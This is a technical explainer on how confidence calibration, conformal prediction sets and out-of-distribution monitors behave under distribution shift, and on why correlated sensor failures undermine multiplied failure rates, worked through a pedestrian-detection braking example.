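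In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) resampled five labelled text datasets so that only the class frequencies changed. They compared Jev, a commercial model with no training on the tasks, with a classifier fine-tuned on each dataset. Under 50 moderate shifts, Jev's expected calibration error (ECE) grew significantly more than the fine-tuned classifier's on only one dataset, by 1.7 percentage points. Over 2,000 simulated shifts, the average difference was at most one point on any dataset. Before any shift, Jev's ECE was 9.5% on financial news and 27.9% on hate speech. A correction that needs no labels lowered its ECE under shift by 2.7 points on financial news and 1.8 points on hate speech. Recalibration on labelled data from before the shift lowered it much further.

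For these models, the original miscalibration caused more error than the change in class frequencies. This is weak reassurance about rare failures, because the change from 0.001 to 0.0052 in the pedestrian example multiplies the risk by about five but would add only about 0.004 to the ECE.

### What unlabelled data cannot show

Choosing between the two corrections requires information beyond the inputs. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a pneumonia model whose only input is whether the patient coughs. With invented numbers, suppose that in summer 100 of 1,000 patients cough and 10 of the 1,000 have pneumonia, 9 of whom cough. The probability of pneumonia given a cough is 9%. In winter, 200 of 1,000 patients cough, and this is all the unlabelled data show under either kind of shift. If this is covariate shift, perhaps because dusty air causes coughs and pneumonia in the same proportion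 as before, the probability is still 9%. If it is label shift, the formula above puts the share of patients with pneumonia at 13.4%, and the probability given a cough rises to 60%.

Concept shift is harder still, because the inputs need not change. In the two towns with dim shapes at the kerb, the shapes can look the same and appear equally often. The detector then gives the same scores in both towns, and any monitor that sees only images and scores gives the same output, even though the true probability differs by a factor of ten. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) includes a controlled test of this, in which label-free methods gave identical outputs in all 180 pairs. Unusual images can be a sign that something has changed, but estimating the new probability requires labels.

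Even with labels, it is not always possible to tell why calibration failed. In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026), Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues trained models on 134,804 loans from 2013 and tested them on 293,057 loans from 2016, by which time the default rate had risen from 15.6% to 23.3%. The models ranked borrowers about as well as before, but their probabilities no longer matched how often borrowers defaulted. Adding the same constant to the log-odds of every prediction removed most of the mismatch. The correction for label shift has this form, yet they conclude that the data cannot identify the cause. When they planted artificial changes in the labels, their tests detected only the larger ones, so a smaller concept shift could have gone unnoticed. They chose the constant to match the actual 2016 default rate,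 which a lender would not know when granting the loans.

### Experiments with images

For image models, researchers usually skip the theory and measure. They calibrate a network on familiar images and then compute its ECE on distorted or newly collected ones. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, set the pattern with 80 distortions (16 types such as blur, at five strengths) of two standard photograph collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The table gives the median ECE over the distorted versions and the level that the worst quarter exceeded:

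| | Raw scores | Temperature scaling | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10, worst quarter above | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet, median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet, worst quarter above | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling fitted on clean images still improved calibration on distorted ones, but ensembles did better. In a model of advertising clicks with some input categories scrambled, temperature scaling raised the median expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.097 to 0.113. For several years, the usual lesson was that distribution shift makes networks overconfident and that a correction fitted beforehand only partly helps.

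Hekler and colleagues found in 2025 that a change in conditions can lower the ECE of newer image networks. On ImageNet-V2, a later set of photographs collected by the same procedure as the original, the ECE of the newer networks fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of older designs rose by 0.016 to 0.051. The newer networks start out underconfident, so the gap between confidence and accuracy can shrink when accuracy falls more than confidence. Suppose a network is right on 86% of familiar images with an average confidence of 77%, and blur lowers its accuracy to 71% but its confidence only to 70%. The gap shrinks from nine points to one, although the network now makes twice as many errors. If an engineer had first used temperature scaling to raise the confidence on familiar images to 86%, the same blur might have left it at 79%, eight points too high. Hekler and colleagues saw this with a network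 called EVA. Temperature scaling fitted on clean photographs raised its ECE by 0.018 at the second-strongest level of distortion and by 0.034 at the strongest.

The stability did not extend to medical images. When Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned networks on photographs of skin lesions and distorted the test images, the newer designs also became worse calibrated as their accuracy fell. The researchers attribute the previous stability to extensive pretraining on photographs similar to those used in the earlier tests.

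Roschewitz and colleagues studied changes that occur in practice, such as a different mammography scanner, another laboratory's staining method, or wildlife cameras in new places. Across eight tasks, networks fine-tuned from foundation models (large networks pretrained on broad data) were better calibrated under these changes than networks trained from scratch, and ensembles of three were better calibrated than their individual members. For single networks, the most effective step was to add photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, to the images used for calibration, about one for every ten. This often made calibration worse on images from the original conditions, probably because the textures lead the calibration step to lower confidence on all images, which helps only where accuracy has dropped. In ensembles, adding textures often made calibration worse, and calibrating each member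 without them before averaging worked better.

The worst results come from satellite and aerial images. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) froze 16 image encoders, nearly all of them pretrained, and trained only a final layer on each of four classification datasets. They then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images. On clean images the encoders averaged 84% accuracy, with an ECE below 0.04 for the main groups. At the third of five levels of cloud, accuracy fell to 34%. The encoders pretrained on satellite and aerial images then had an average ECE of 0.400, and temperature scaling fitted on clean images left it at 0.403. Replacing the final layer with one based on a Gaussian process roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108.

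The encoders' calibration ranking on clean images had almost no relation to their ranking under cloud (a rank correlation of 0.07), so it would be little help in choosing a component for cloudy conditions. Discarding the least confident 10% of answers also stopped improving accuracy as the cloud thickened, so a confidence threshold would not have caught the errors.

Differences in severity explain part of the disagreement between these studies. ImageNet-V2 is a mild change, while the heavier clouds hid most of the visual information the encoders needed. Motion blur reduced accuracy less, and 13 of the 16 encoders still had an ECE below 0.2 at its third level. Calibration before the shift also matters. Hekler and colleagues found that shift raised confidence relative to accuracy in every kind of network. Underconfidence in the newer networks offset this rise, but Lehmann's encoders were not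 underconfident to begin with.

The role of pretraining is less clear. Encoders pretrained on satellite and aerial images did worse under cloud than those pretrained on everyday photographs, which had an average ECE of 0.241. The opposite would be expected if pretraining on similar images gave protection. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that training on everyday photographs often includes blurred and recoloured copies, which may teach a network to react to such damage. They could not test this because the two groups of encoders also differed in size and design. Unlike Hekler and colleagues, they also did not fine-tune whole networks. An engineer with a new detector therefore cannot predict the size of the error from published results, or even be sure of its direction.

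### Conformal prediction under shift

Conformal prediction does not need calibrated scores. It gives a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. For each of n labelled calibration cases, the engineer computes the correct label's misfit, a measure of how badly it fits the model's output, such as one minus the probability the model gave it. The cutoff is the kth smallest misfit, where k is 0.9 × (n + 1) rounded up. For a new case, the set includes every label whose misfit is no greater than the cutoff. If the new case comes from the same distribution as the calibration cases, its correct label's misfit is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks, so the set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time, even if the model is poor.

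The guarantee requires many calibration cases when the permitted failure probability is low. If that probability is 0.0001 and there are fewer than 9,999 calibration cases, the required rank exceeds the number of cases, so the set has to include every label. The guarantee also holds only on average across cases. In a simulation in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026), one method's sets contained the correct label in 90.1% of all cases but only 61.8% of the hard ones.

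When conditions change, even the average guarantee no longer holds. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports tests of ten CIFAR-10 classifiers on two newer collections of similar photographs. Sets of labels designed to include the correct one 80% of the time did so 66% of the time on one collection and 64% on the other. The paper's correction raised these figures to 92% and 88%, but the average set grew from 0.9 labels to more than two. Calibrating on labelled images from the new collections gave almost exactly 80% coverage, with about 1.4 labels per set.

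Shift can also make the prediction sets too cautious. In a small simulation in *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), coverage rose from 90% to 94.6% because the new inputs were easier to predict. The size of a shift is also a poor guide to the harm it causes. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) found only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation (0.29, p = 0.49) between the size of the shift and the paper's measure of a model's vulnerability.

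The importance weights described above can restore the guarantee. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) weights the calibration cases by q(x)/p(x), and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats label shift in the same way. Both start from a known ratio. Without one, *C-GRPO* (2026) gives a lower limit:

coverage in use ≥ 1 − δ − ε − 1/(n + 1)

δ is the permitted failure probability, and ε is the total variation distance between the old and new data distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. In the paper's experiments on language models, the actual coverage stayed above this limit. But if 5% of encounters are of a kind absent from the calibration data, ε is at least 0.05. If δ is 0.001, the guaranteed upper limit on the failure probability is then at least 0.051, which is too high to be useful for an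 emergency brake.

### A few percent of encounters, most of the risk

In the braking system, the camera detector misses 1 in 1,000 pedestrians in familiar conditions. Suppose a small share of encounters now takes place in snow, which was absent from the calibration data:

| Encounters in snow | Miss rate in snow | Overall miss rate | Share of all misses that occur in snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1% | 0.00127 | 24% |
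| 1% | 10% | 0.00199 | 50% |
| 3% | 10% | 0.00397 | 76% |
| 5% | 10% | 0.00595 | 84% |

If the miss rate in snow is r times the rate in familiar conditions, snow accounts for half of all misses once it makes up 1/(1 + r) of encounters. A detector that starts with a 0.1% miss rate has room for a hundredfold increase, which would bring it to 10%. The error rate of Lehmann's encoders was only about four times higher at the third level of cloud than on clean images, but it was already 16% on clean images, so it had far less room to grow.

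For the third row, if the radar and lidar detector still misses 1 in 1,000 pedestrians in all weather and independently of the camera, the plain product rises from 1 in 1,000,000 to about 4 in 1,000,000. The expected time between failures for the fleet with 100,000 encounters a year then falls from ten years to two and a half.

The camera's scores might show little of this. If they implied a miss rate of 1% in snow when the true rate was 10%, the average miss rate they implied over all encounters would be 0.00127, less than a third of the true 0.00397.

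Halving the miss rate on familiar roads would lower the overall rate by only 12%, so better data from those roads would hardly change the result. Labeled data from snow would help much more. By the rule of three, 300 independent encounters in snow without a miss would put the 95% upper limit on the miss rate in snow at 1%, and the overall rate at no more than about 0.0013. A detector that misses one pedestrian in ten in snow would have a 99.5% chance of missing at least one in the first 50 encounters.

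## Can an out-of-distribution score be read as a probability?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) score ranks inputs by how unusual they look. If the braking system's monitor gives a snowy image a score of 0.8, this does not mean there is an 80% chance that the image comes from conditions absent from the training data, or an 80% chance that the camera detector will miss a pedestrian. To estimate the probability that an input comes from outside the training distribution, an engineer also needs a definition of "outside" and a base rate, which is the share of inputs that come from there. Estimating the probability of an error requires counts of the detector's errors.

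### How monitors compute the scores

Many OOD scores reuse numbers that the network already computes. The simplest is the maximum softmax probability, which is the confidence score itself, with low values taken as a sign of an unfamiliar input. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) note in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that it remains competitive with newer methods. But a network trained on "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "empty road" has to divide 100% probability among those three classes even if the image shows a horse.

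The energy score also depends on the overall size of the raw values. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the formula

energy = −log Σ e^z(k)

where z(k) is the raw value for class k. High energy suggests an unfamiliar input. Raw values of 4, 1 and 0 have an energy of −4.07. Subtracting 3 from each leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but raises the energy to −1.07.

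Feature-based scores look one step earlier in the network, at the list of numbers (the features) from which the last layer computes the raw values. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features e(x) lie from the average features μ(c) of the nearest class:

distance = min over c of (e(x) − μ(c)) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ(c))ᵀ

Σ is the covariance matrix of the features, so the formula measures distance relative to their usual spread. With a single feature that averages 10 and has a standard deviation of 2, an input of 16 is three standard deviations from the average and scores 9.

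Engineers can also train a generative model to estimate the density p(x) of the training data around an input. A density depends on the units of measurement. If an object is equally likely to be anywhere along a 10-metre stretch of road, the density of its position is 0.1 per metre, or 0.001 per centimetre.

The usual test of a monitor, the AUROC, cannot show whether its scores are probabilities. The AUROC is the chance that the monitor rates a randomly chosen familiar input as more familiar than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. It is 0.5 for a useless monitor and 1 for a perfect one. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that any transformation that preserves the ranking of the scores leaves the AUROC unchanged. A monitor that gives three images scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8 therefore has the same AUROC as one that gives them 0.801, 0.802 and 0.808.

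### Unusual, from outside, or wrong

Bayes' rule connects how unusual an input is to the probability that it comes from outside. If π is the base rate, then

P(outside | x) = p(x | outside) × π / [p(x | outside) × π + p(x | inside) × (1 − π)]

A density model supplies only p(x | inside), which isn't enough to calculate the probability that an input came from outside. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a measurement that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for familiar inputs and on 2 for outside inputs. Values of −2 and 2 are equally unusual among familiar inputs. But if one input in 1,000 comes from outside, the formula gives an input with a value of 2 about a 0.7% probability of being from outside, and an input with a value of −2 about 1 in 400,000.

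A density model that fits its data better can be worse at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Li and colleagues fitted one bell-shaped cluster per class to the features of an ImageNet network. As they made the clusters fit the in-distribution images less well, the model got steadily better at detecting out-of-distribution images.

The probability of an error can differ from both of these quantities. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested a network on brightened photographs from CIFAR-10, a ten-class image collection. The network classified 93.7% of the original test images correctly, 80.4% at twice the brightness and 37.9% at four times. Rejecting every image at twice the brightness would therefore discard about four correct answers for each wrong one. The same network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, even though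 these are inside the training distribution by any definition.

### Why most alarms can be false

In practice a monitor compares the score with a threshold and raises an alarm. Suppose it catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones, and 1 input in 1,000 is unfamiliar. Of a million inputs, 1,000 are unfamiliar and 950 of them raise an alarm. So do 5% of the 999,000 familiar inputs, or 49,950. The share of alarms that are right is

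950 / (950 + 49,950) = 1.9%

The base rate has a large effect on this share:

| Unfamiliar inputs | Alarms per million inputs | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 140,000 | 68% |
| 1 in 100 | 59,000 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50,900 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50,090 | 0.19% |

If 1 in 1,000 inputs is unfamiliar, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1% for half the alarms to be correct. The absence of an alarm is more informative, because only about 1 in 19,000 inputs that trigger no alarm is unfamiliar.

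Some monitors are classifiers trained on examples of familiar and outside inputs, and their output looks like the probability in Bayes' rule. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that an ideal classifier's output would be that probability if the outside inputs encountered in use resemble the training examples and are as common as their weight in training implies. Developers usually give the two groups equal weight, which amounts to assuming that half of all inputs come from outside. If the true share is 1 in 1,000, an output of 0.9 corresponds to a probability of about 0.9%.

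An alarm changes the error probability by less than its detection rate might suggest. Suppose the camera misses 10% of pedestrians in unfamiliar conditions and 0.1% in familiar ones, and the alarm carries no other information about misses. After an alarm, the probability of a miss is

0.019 × 0.1 + 0.981 × 0.001 ≈ 0.003

This is more than twice the average of 0.0011 and may justify slowing down, but it is nowhere near 0.95.

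These corrections need a base rate, which may be unknown. The National Academies list two related problems as open research questions: how to bound the distribution shift a system will encounter, and how to estimate the number of kinds of object missing from its training data.

### What counts as outside

The base rate also depends on which inputs count as out-of-distribution (OOD). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's operational design domain, the conditions its engineers designed it for. A rare European sign is inside that domain but may be nearly absent from the training data. The network may also fail to learn a sign because of how its developers tuned the training. The paper counts all three cases as OOD,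 but they occur at different frequencies and need different remedies.

Guérin and colleagues doubt that anyone can draw an objective boundary between in-distribution and OOD images, because there is no clear level of brightness at which a photograph becomes OOD. They mention a clearer definition, under which a set of images is OOD if the network's accuracy on it falls below a chosen limit. But this definition applies to sets, so it doesn't give meaning to the probability that a single image is OOD.

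The choice of score can also implicitly define what counts as out-of-distribution. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that ranking inputs by density is equivalent to ranking them with an ideal classifier that separates the training data from uniform random noise. That definition suits a car poorly, because a car will encounter snow and unfamiliar vehicles much more often than random pixels.

Detection rates vary with the kind of unfamiliar image. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network trained by outlier exposure, which trains a network to give low confidence on a varied collection of unrelated images. With the threshold set to flag 5% of familiar images, the monitor missed none of the random noise, 10% of photographs of house numbers, and 54% of images from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes. If 1 in 1,000 images were unfamiliar and the monitor detected 46% of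 them, as it did for CIFAR-100, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

Engineers can set aside some known novel inputs and use them to calibrate the estimated probability that an input is novel. The National Academies warn that this works only if those examples represent the novel inputs the system will encounter, which nobody can test before deployment.

### The critiques and the replies

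Li and colleagues consider the whole approach misconceived when the monitor relies on a classifier trained only on familiar classes. Such a classifier learns features that distinguish those classes from each other, but its training doesn't require it to learn features that distinguish them from everything else. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped almost completely, and the Mahalanobis distance achieved an AUROC of only 0.537.

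Scores based on the network's uncertainty have a different weakness, because familiar images can be ambiguous and outside images can look clear. The networks were about as uncertain about ImageNet photographs showing several objects as they were about outside images, with an AUROC of around 0.6 between the two groups. When the threshold flagged 5% of familiar images, these scores missed more than 60% of outside images on average across 14 models and several outside datasets.

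Li and colleagues also tested the usual remedies. Detection improved slowly with model size. Even with features from a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, a classifier trained on labelled examples of both groups could not fully separate ImageNet images from those in a similar outside collection. Measures of epistemic uncertainty became less useful as the training data grew, because uncertainty about the model's parameters shrank while outside inputs remained possible. Outlier exposure improved detection on most benchmarks but cut accuracy on altered images of familiar classes by more than 10%. In the braking system, it could therefore help the monitor recognise snow but make the detector less accurate in snowy conditions.

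Some poor results come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a monitor that scored an AUROC of 0.326 on a document benchmark, far worse than guessing. The class meant to be outside the training data, memos, had been included in it, so the monitor correctly scored memos as familiar. After Balachandran removed them and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911. Yet the corrected tests also support Li and colleagues. In 19 settings without this fault, a simple classifier with labelled examples of outside inputs reached an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no monitor without such examples matched it. The information needed to detect outside inputs was available, but the monitors could not isolate it without labelled examples.

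The obvious response is to train on examples of out-of-distribution inputs, as Bitterwolf and colleagues do. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a further class for anything else. It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but had trouble rejecting hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Examples of snow should therefore help a monitor recognise snow, and perhaps sleet, but they give little reason to expect it to recognise an overturned lorry.

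Guérin and colleagues object to out-of-distribution (OOD) detection as a goal. They used the known labels to simulate a perfect OOD monitor in 54 scenarios, which combined 27 datasets with two network designs. Even when the OOD images showed new kinds of object, which the network always gets wrong, the perfect monitor caught a median of less than 93% of errors. It did worse on altered images and on adversarial images, which are manipulated to cause errors. These test sets contain far more OOD images than most systems would encounter. If 1 image in 1,000 showed a new kind of object and the network was right on 93.7% of the rest, a perfect OOD monitor would catch fewer than 2% of all errors.

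One proposal is to judge monitors by whether they reject wrong answers, which is called out-of-model-scope detection. This changes which monitor looks best. The Outside-the-Box monitor caught the largest share of errors, but not the largest share of out-of-distribution images. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose alarm thresholds, adopts this standard. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies the distinction between out-of-distribution inputs and wrong answers to cameras that guide aircraft landings.

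This standard is closer to what a risk calculation needs, but OOD alarms are still useful. Hodge and colleagues point out that safety claims hold only within the operational design domain. If a car leaves that domain, its measured miss rate may no longer apply, even if the detector happens to be right about the next ten pedestrians.

Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) also ask whether an error would make the whole system fail, in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, a position paper without experiments. If a delivery drone overlooks an unfamiliar bird far away, probably nothing happens, but if it overlooks a nearby tree, it can crash. A monitor that treats the two errors alike could catch most errors and still miss those that make the system fail.

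### The alarm as a branch in an event tree

If the alarm goes off at a fixed threshold, as Aravantinos and Schlicht propose, engineers can measure how often it does so in each stated condition. They can then enter these frequencies in an event tree, as they would for any other safety system. Analysts have modelled the run-time guard on TaxiNet, a network that guides taxiing aircraft, in a similar way.

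Take the earlier case with 3% of encounters in snow and camera miss rates of 10% there and 0.1% elsewhere. The monitor raises an alarm in 95% of snowy encounters and 5% of familiar ones. For 10 million encounters, the tree has four paths:

| Conditions | Monitor | Encounters | Missed pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Alarm | 485,000 | 485 |
| Familiar | No alarm | 9,215,000 | 9,215 |
| Snow | Alarm | 285,000 | 28,500 |
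| Snow | No alarm | 15,000 | 1,500 |

The camera misses 39,700 pedestrians, and 10,715 of these misses raise no alarm. If slowing down prevents nine in ten of the collisions that flagged misses would otherwise cause, about 2,900 still happen. The camera and monitor together then fail about 13,600 times, roughly a third as often as the camera alone. Most of the remaining failures are unflagged misses in familiar conditions, so even a monitor that recognised snow perfectly would leave more than 9,000 failures.

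The table multiplies the alarm rate by the miss rate within each condition, which is correct only if the two are independent. They may well be related when the monitor uses the network's own features, because a pedestrian whose features resemble those of an empty road can be missed without triggering an alarm. If the camera missed 40% of pedestrians in snowy encounters that raised no alarm, there would be 6,000 unflagged misses in snow instead of 1,500. Engineers should therefore count encounters that have both a miss and no alarm. In the table, these make up 0.5% of snowy encounters. By the rule of three, engineers would need about 600 independent snowy encounters with no unflagged misses to show that the true share is no higher.

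Each detection rate also applies only to the condition in which it was measured, so engineers cannot use a rate measured in snow for fog or low sun. Driver-assistance systems on public roads have failed to detect poor visibility.

False alarms need a separate count, because they also occur when there is no pedestrian. At ten images a second, a 5% false-alarm rate per image means an average of one false alarm every two seconds. The alarms will not be evenly spaced. Sinha and colleagues note that a car usually drives through only one kind of weather on a trip, so its inputs are correlated over time. A rate per trip or per hour of driving is therefore more useful than a rate per image.

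The tree should also include what happens after an alarm. Hodge and colleagues list a request for human help and a switch to a safe mode with reduced performance as possible responses. Either can fail, and the response can create a new hazard. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a drone with limited sensing landing on a busy road. The tree needs a probability for each of these outcomes, and it should include the hazards of the response after false alarms as well as correct ones.

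No measured detection rate exists for conditions that nobody anticipated. Gansch and Adee (2023), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, call this ontological uncertainty. They argue that a system's built-in uncertainty estimates can hardly cope with it, and that observing the system in use is a better way to reduce it. A cautious analyst would add a branch to the tree for such conditions and assume that the monitor flags none of them. If these conditions occurred in 1 in 1,000 encounters and the camera missed half the pedestrians in them, the branch would add 5,000 unflagged misses, nearly half as many as the rest of the tree.

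## What happens to the result when components fail together?

The braking system's estimated failure rate of one in a million encounters comes from multiplying two miss rates of 1 in 1,000. Multiplying them is correct only if the radar-and-lidar detector is no more likely than usual to miss a pedestrian that the camera detector has missed. Testing the two detectors separately cannot show whether this is true, however large the tests or well calibrated the scores.

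### Limits that hold under any dependence

Even when an analyst knows nothing about how two failures are related, their separate probabilities limit the result. These limits are the Fréchet bounds, after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet:

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

max(P(A), P(B)) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, P(A) + P(B))

Two parts cannot both fail more often than either one fails, which gives the upper limit for the AND gate. The lower limit is above 0 only if the two probabilities add up to more than 1, because then some overlap is unavoidable. For the OR gate, the result is highest when the failures never overlap and lowest when they overlap as much as possible. The same reasoning extends to more parts. If each part fails with probability 0.001, the ranges are:

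| Gate | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR, ten parts | 0.001 | 0.00996 | 0.01 |
| AND, two parts | 0 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |

Assuming independence under this OR gate may overstate the risk tenfold but cannot understate it by more than half a percent. Under the AND gate, the same assumption can understate the risk a thousandfold, and adding parts increases the possible error. With three parts, the product falls to 1 in a billion, but the true risk could still be as high as 1 in 1,000.

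The correlation ρ between two failures determines where in the range a system lies. It is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if they always coincide. For two components with the same failure probability p,

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Dividing by p gives the probability that the second component fails when the first has failed, which is p + ρ(1 − p). For rare failures this is almost equal to ρ. A correlation of 0.1 therefore means that the second detector misses about one in ten of the pedestrians that the first one misses. For two detectors that each miss 1 in 1,000:

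| Correlation | Both miss, per million encounters | Failures a year in a fleet with 100,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 101 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 600 | 60 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 |

A correlation of 0.01 makes failures eleven times as frequent here, although in many fields it would be too small to report. Investors before 2008 made a related mistake when they underestimated how many mortgages would default together.

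### Common causes

Reliability engineers have long known that redundant parts can fail together. They call it common-cause failure when one shared cause, such as a flood or a bad batch of parts, disables several components. The beta-factor model is a simple way to include it. It assigns a share β of each component's failure probability to causes that disable all the components at once and treats the rest as independent. For two components,

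P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

β is hard to estimate. *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Shorthill, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which covers digital control systems in nuclear plants, uses a variant of the method meant for designs with little failure data. Analysts grade a design's defences against shared failure in seven areas, including testing, safety culture and the similarity of inputs, and the grades add up to β. It ranges from 0.00076 with the strongest grade in every area to 0.76 with the weakest, so the analysts' judgement can change the estimated probability of a shared failure by a factor of 1,000.

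Similarity of inputs has by far the largest weight of the seven areas, nearly a third of the total at the weakest grades. Shorthill and colleagues explain that shared inputs matter so much for software because a defect causes a failure only when some condition triggers it. Programs with the same defect therefore fail together when they meet the same condition. Buying from different suppliers may not help. In 1990, Maple, Mathematica and two other mathematics programs gave the same wrong answers, although the programs were written by different companies in different programming languages. The two detectors in the car also share an input, since they look at the same pedestrian in the same weather.

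### Why hard situations make failures coincide

Components can fail together even if they have no defect in common and their developers never met. Eckhardt and Lee showed this in 1985 with a statistical model of programs written separately to the same specification, one of the models that *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014) surveys. Let θ(x) be the probability that a program fails in situation x, which measures how difficult x is. Within any one situation, the model treats failures as independent, so two programs both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all situations gives

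P(one fails) = average of θ

P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The joint failure probability exceeds the product by the variance of the difficulty. The product is right only if every situation is equally difficult.

Suppose that 1% of the car's encounters take place in fog and that the two detectors have the same miss rates:

| Conditions | Share of encounters | Each detector misses | Both miss |
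|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 1% | 9% | 0.81% |
| Elsewhere | 99% | 0.01% | 0.000001% |
| All | 100% | 0.0999% | 0.0081% |

Each detector still misses about 1 pedestrian in 1,000, as the fault tree assumed. But both miss the same pedestrian in about 8 of 100,000 encounters, some 80 times the rate given by multiplying their individual miss rates. The fleet would have eight failures a year instead of one every ten years. Nine in ten of the camera's misses happen in fog, where the other detector misses 9% of pedestrians, compared with 0.01% otherwise. The correlation between the two detectors' misses over all encounters is only 0.08. A third detector with the same weakness would make failures only about eleven times rarer, compared with a thousand times if it failed independently of the other two.

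The detectors in this example are conditionally independent, which means that their misses are unrelated once the weather is known. An event tree with a branch for fog therefore gives the right answer if the analyst multiplies the miss rates within each branch before adding the branches. The same order applies to confidence scores. If the scores imply a 9% miss probability in fog and 0.01% elsewhere, multiplying the two detectors' probabilities for each encounter and then averaging the products gives 8 in 100,000. Averaging first and multiplying afterwards gives one in a million. Scores that imply 0.1% in all weather are also calibrated overall, but they give one in a million in either order. Methods for combining monitors can depend on the same independence assumption.

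If the two detectors have trouble in different situations, the covariance of their difficulties replaces the variance in the formula, and it can be negative. Suppose the camera does badly in fog, and the other detector does equally badly near metal barriers, in a different 1% of encounters. Both then miss in only 0.19 per million encounters, about a fifth of the product of their miss rates. The possibility of negative covariance is the theoretical argument for using different kinds of sensor.

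### The argument for multiplying sensors

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, rely on this case to reduce testing. They want dangerous sensing mistakes to occur at most once in 10^9 hours of driving. Testing that directly would take more than 10^9 hours, which they equate to recording 3.3 million cars for a year. They propose three separate sensing subsystems that vote on whether a situation is dangerous.

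They do not assume full independence. For any two subsystems, they assume that

P(both make the mistake) ≤ c × P(first does) × P(second does)

for some constant c. The vote misses a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it. There are three possible pairs, so if each subsystem misses with probability at most p, the vote misses with probability at most 3cp². False alarms, which can cause a dangerous sudden stop, add another 3cp². The total is

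P(dangerous mistake) ≤ 6cp²

With c = 1, a target of 10^−9 allows p to be as high as about 1.3 × 10^−5. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that testing each subsystem on the order of 10^5 examples can replace a test on 10^9 examples.

They expect c to be small for physical reasons. Bad weather affects cameras but hardly affects radar, while metal objects can confuse radar but not cameras. Fog, rain and snow impair both cameras and lidar, but the expected errors differ. The camera may miss an object, while the lidar may report one that isn't there because its light reflects off particles in the air. They also argue that an impaired subsystem can signal the car to slow down, which makes a needless emergency stop less dangerous.

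Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, makes a simpler version of the argument for two channels, one with only cameras and one with radar and lidar. Each channel must be able to drive the car safely alone, so mud on a camera lens does not affect the other channel. He calculates that if each channel has a dangerous failure once in 10^4 hours, both will fail together once in 10^8 hours. A fleet of 100 cars could demonstrate that failure rate for each channel in a few months.

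### Units and arithmetic

Multiplying 10^4 hours by 10^4 hours gives 10^8 square hours, which is not a time between failures. The missing quantity is how long a failure lasts. If two independent channels each fail once in T hours, and their failures last d₁ and d₂ hours on average, then both are in a failed state at the same time about once every

T² / (d₁ + d₂) hours

With T = 10^4, this equals 10^8 hours only if the two durations add up to one hour. If each glitch lasts one second, it is about 1.8 × 10^11 hours. If dirt blinds each channel for five hours at a time, it is 10^7 hours.

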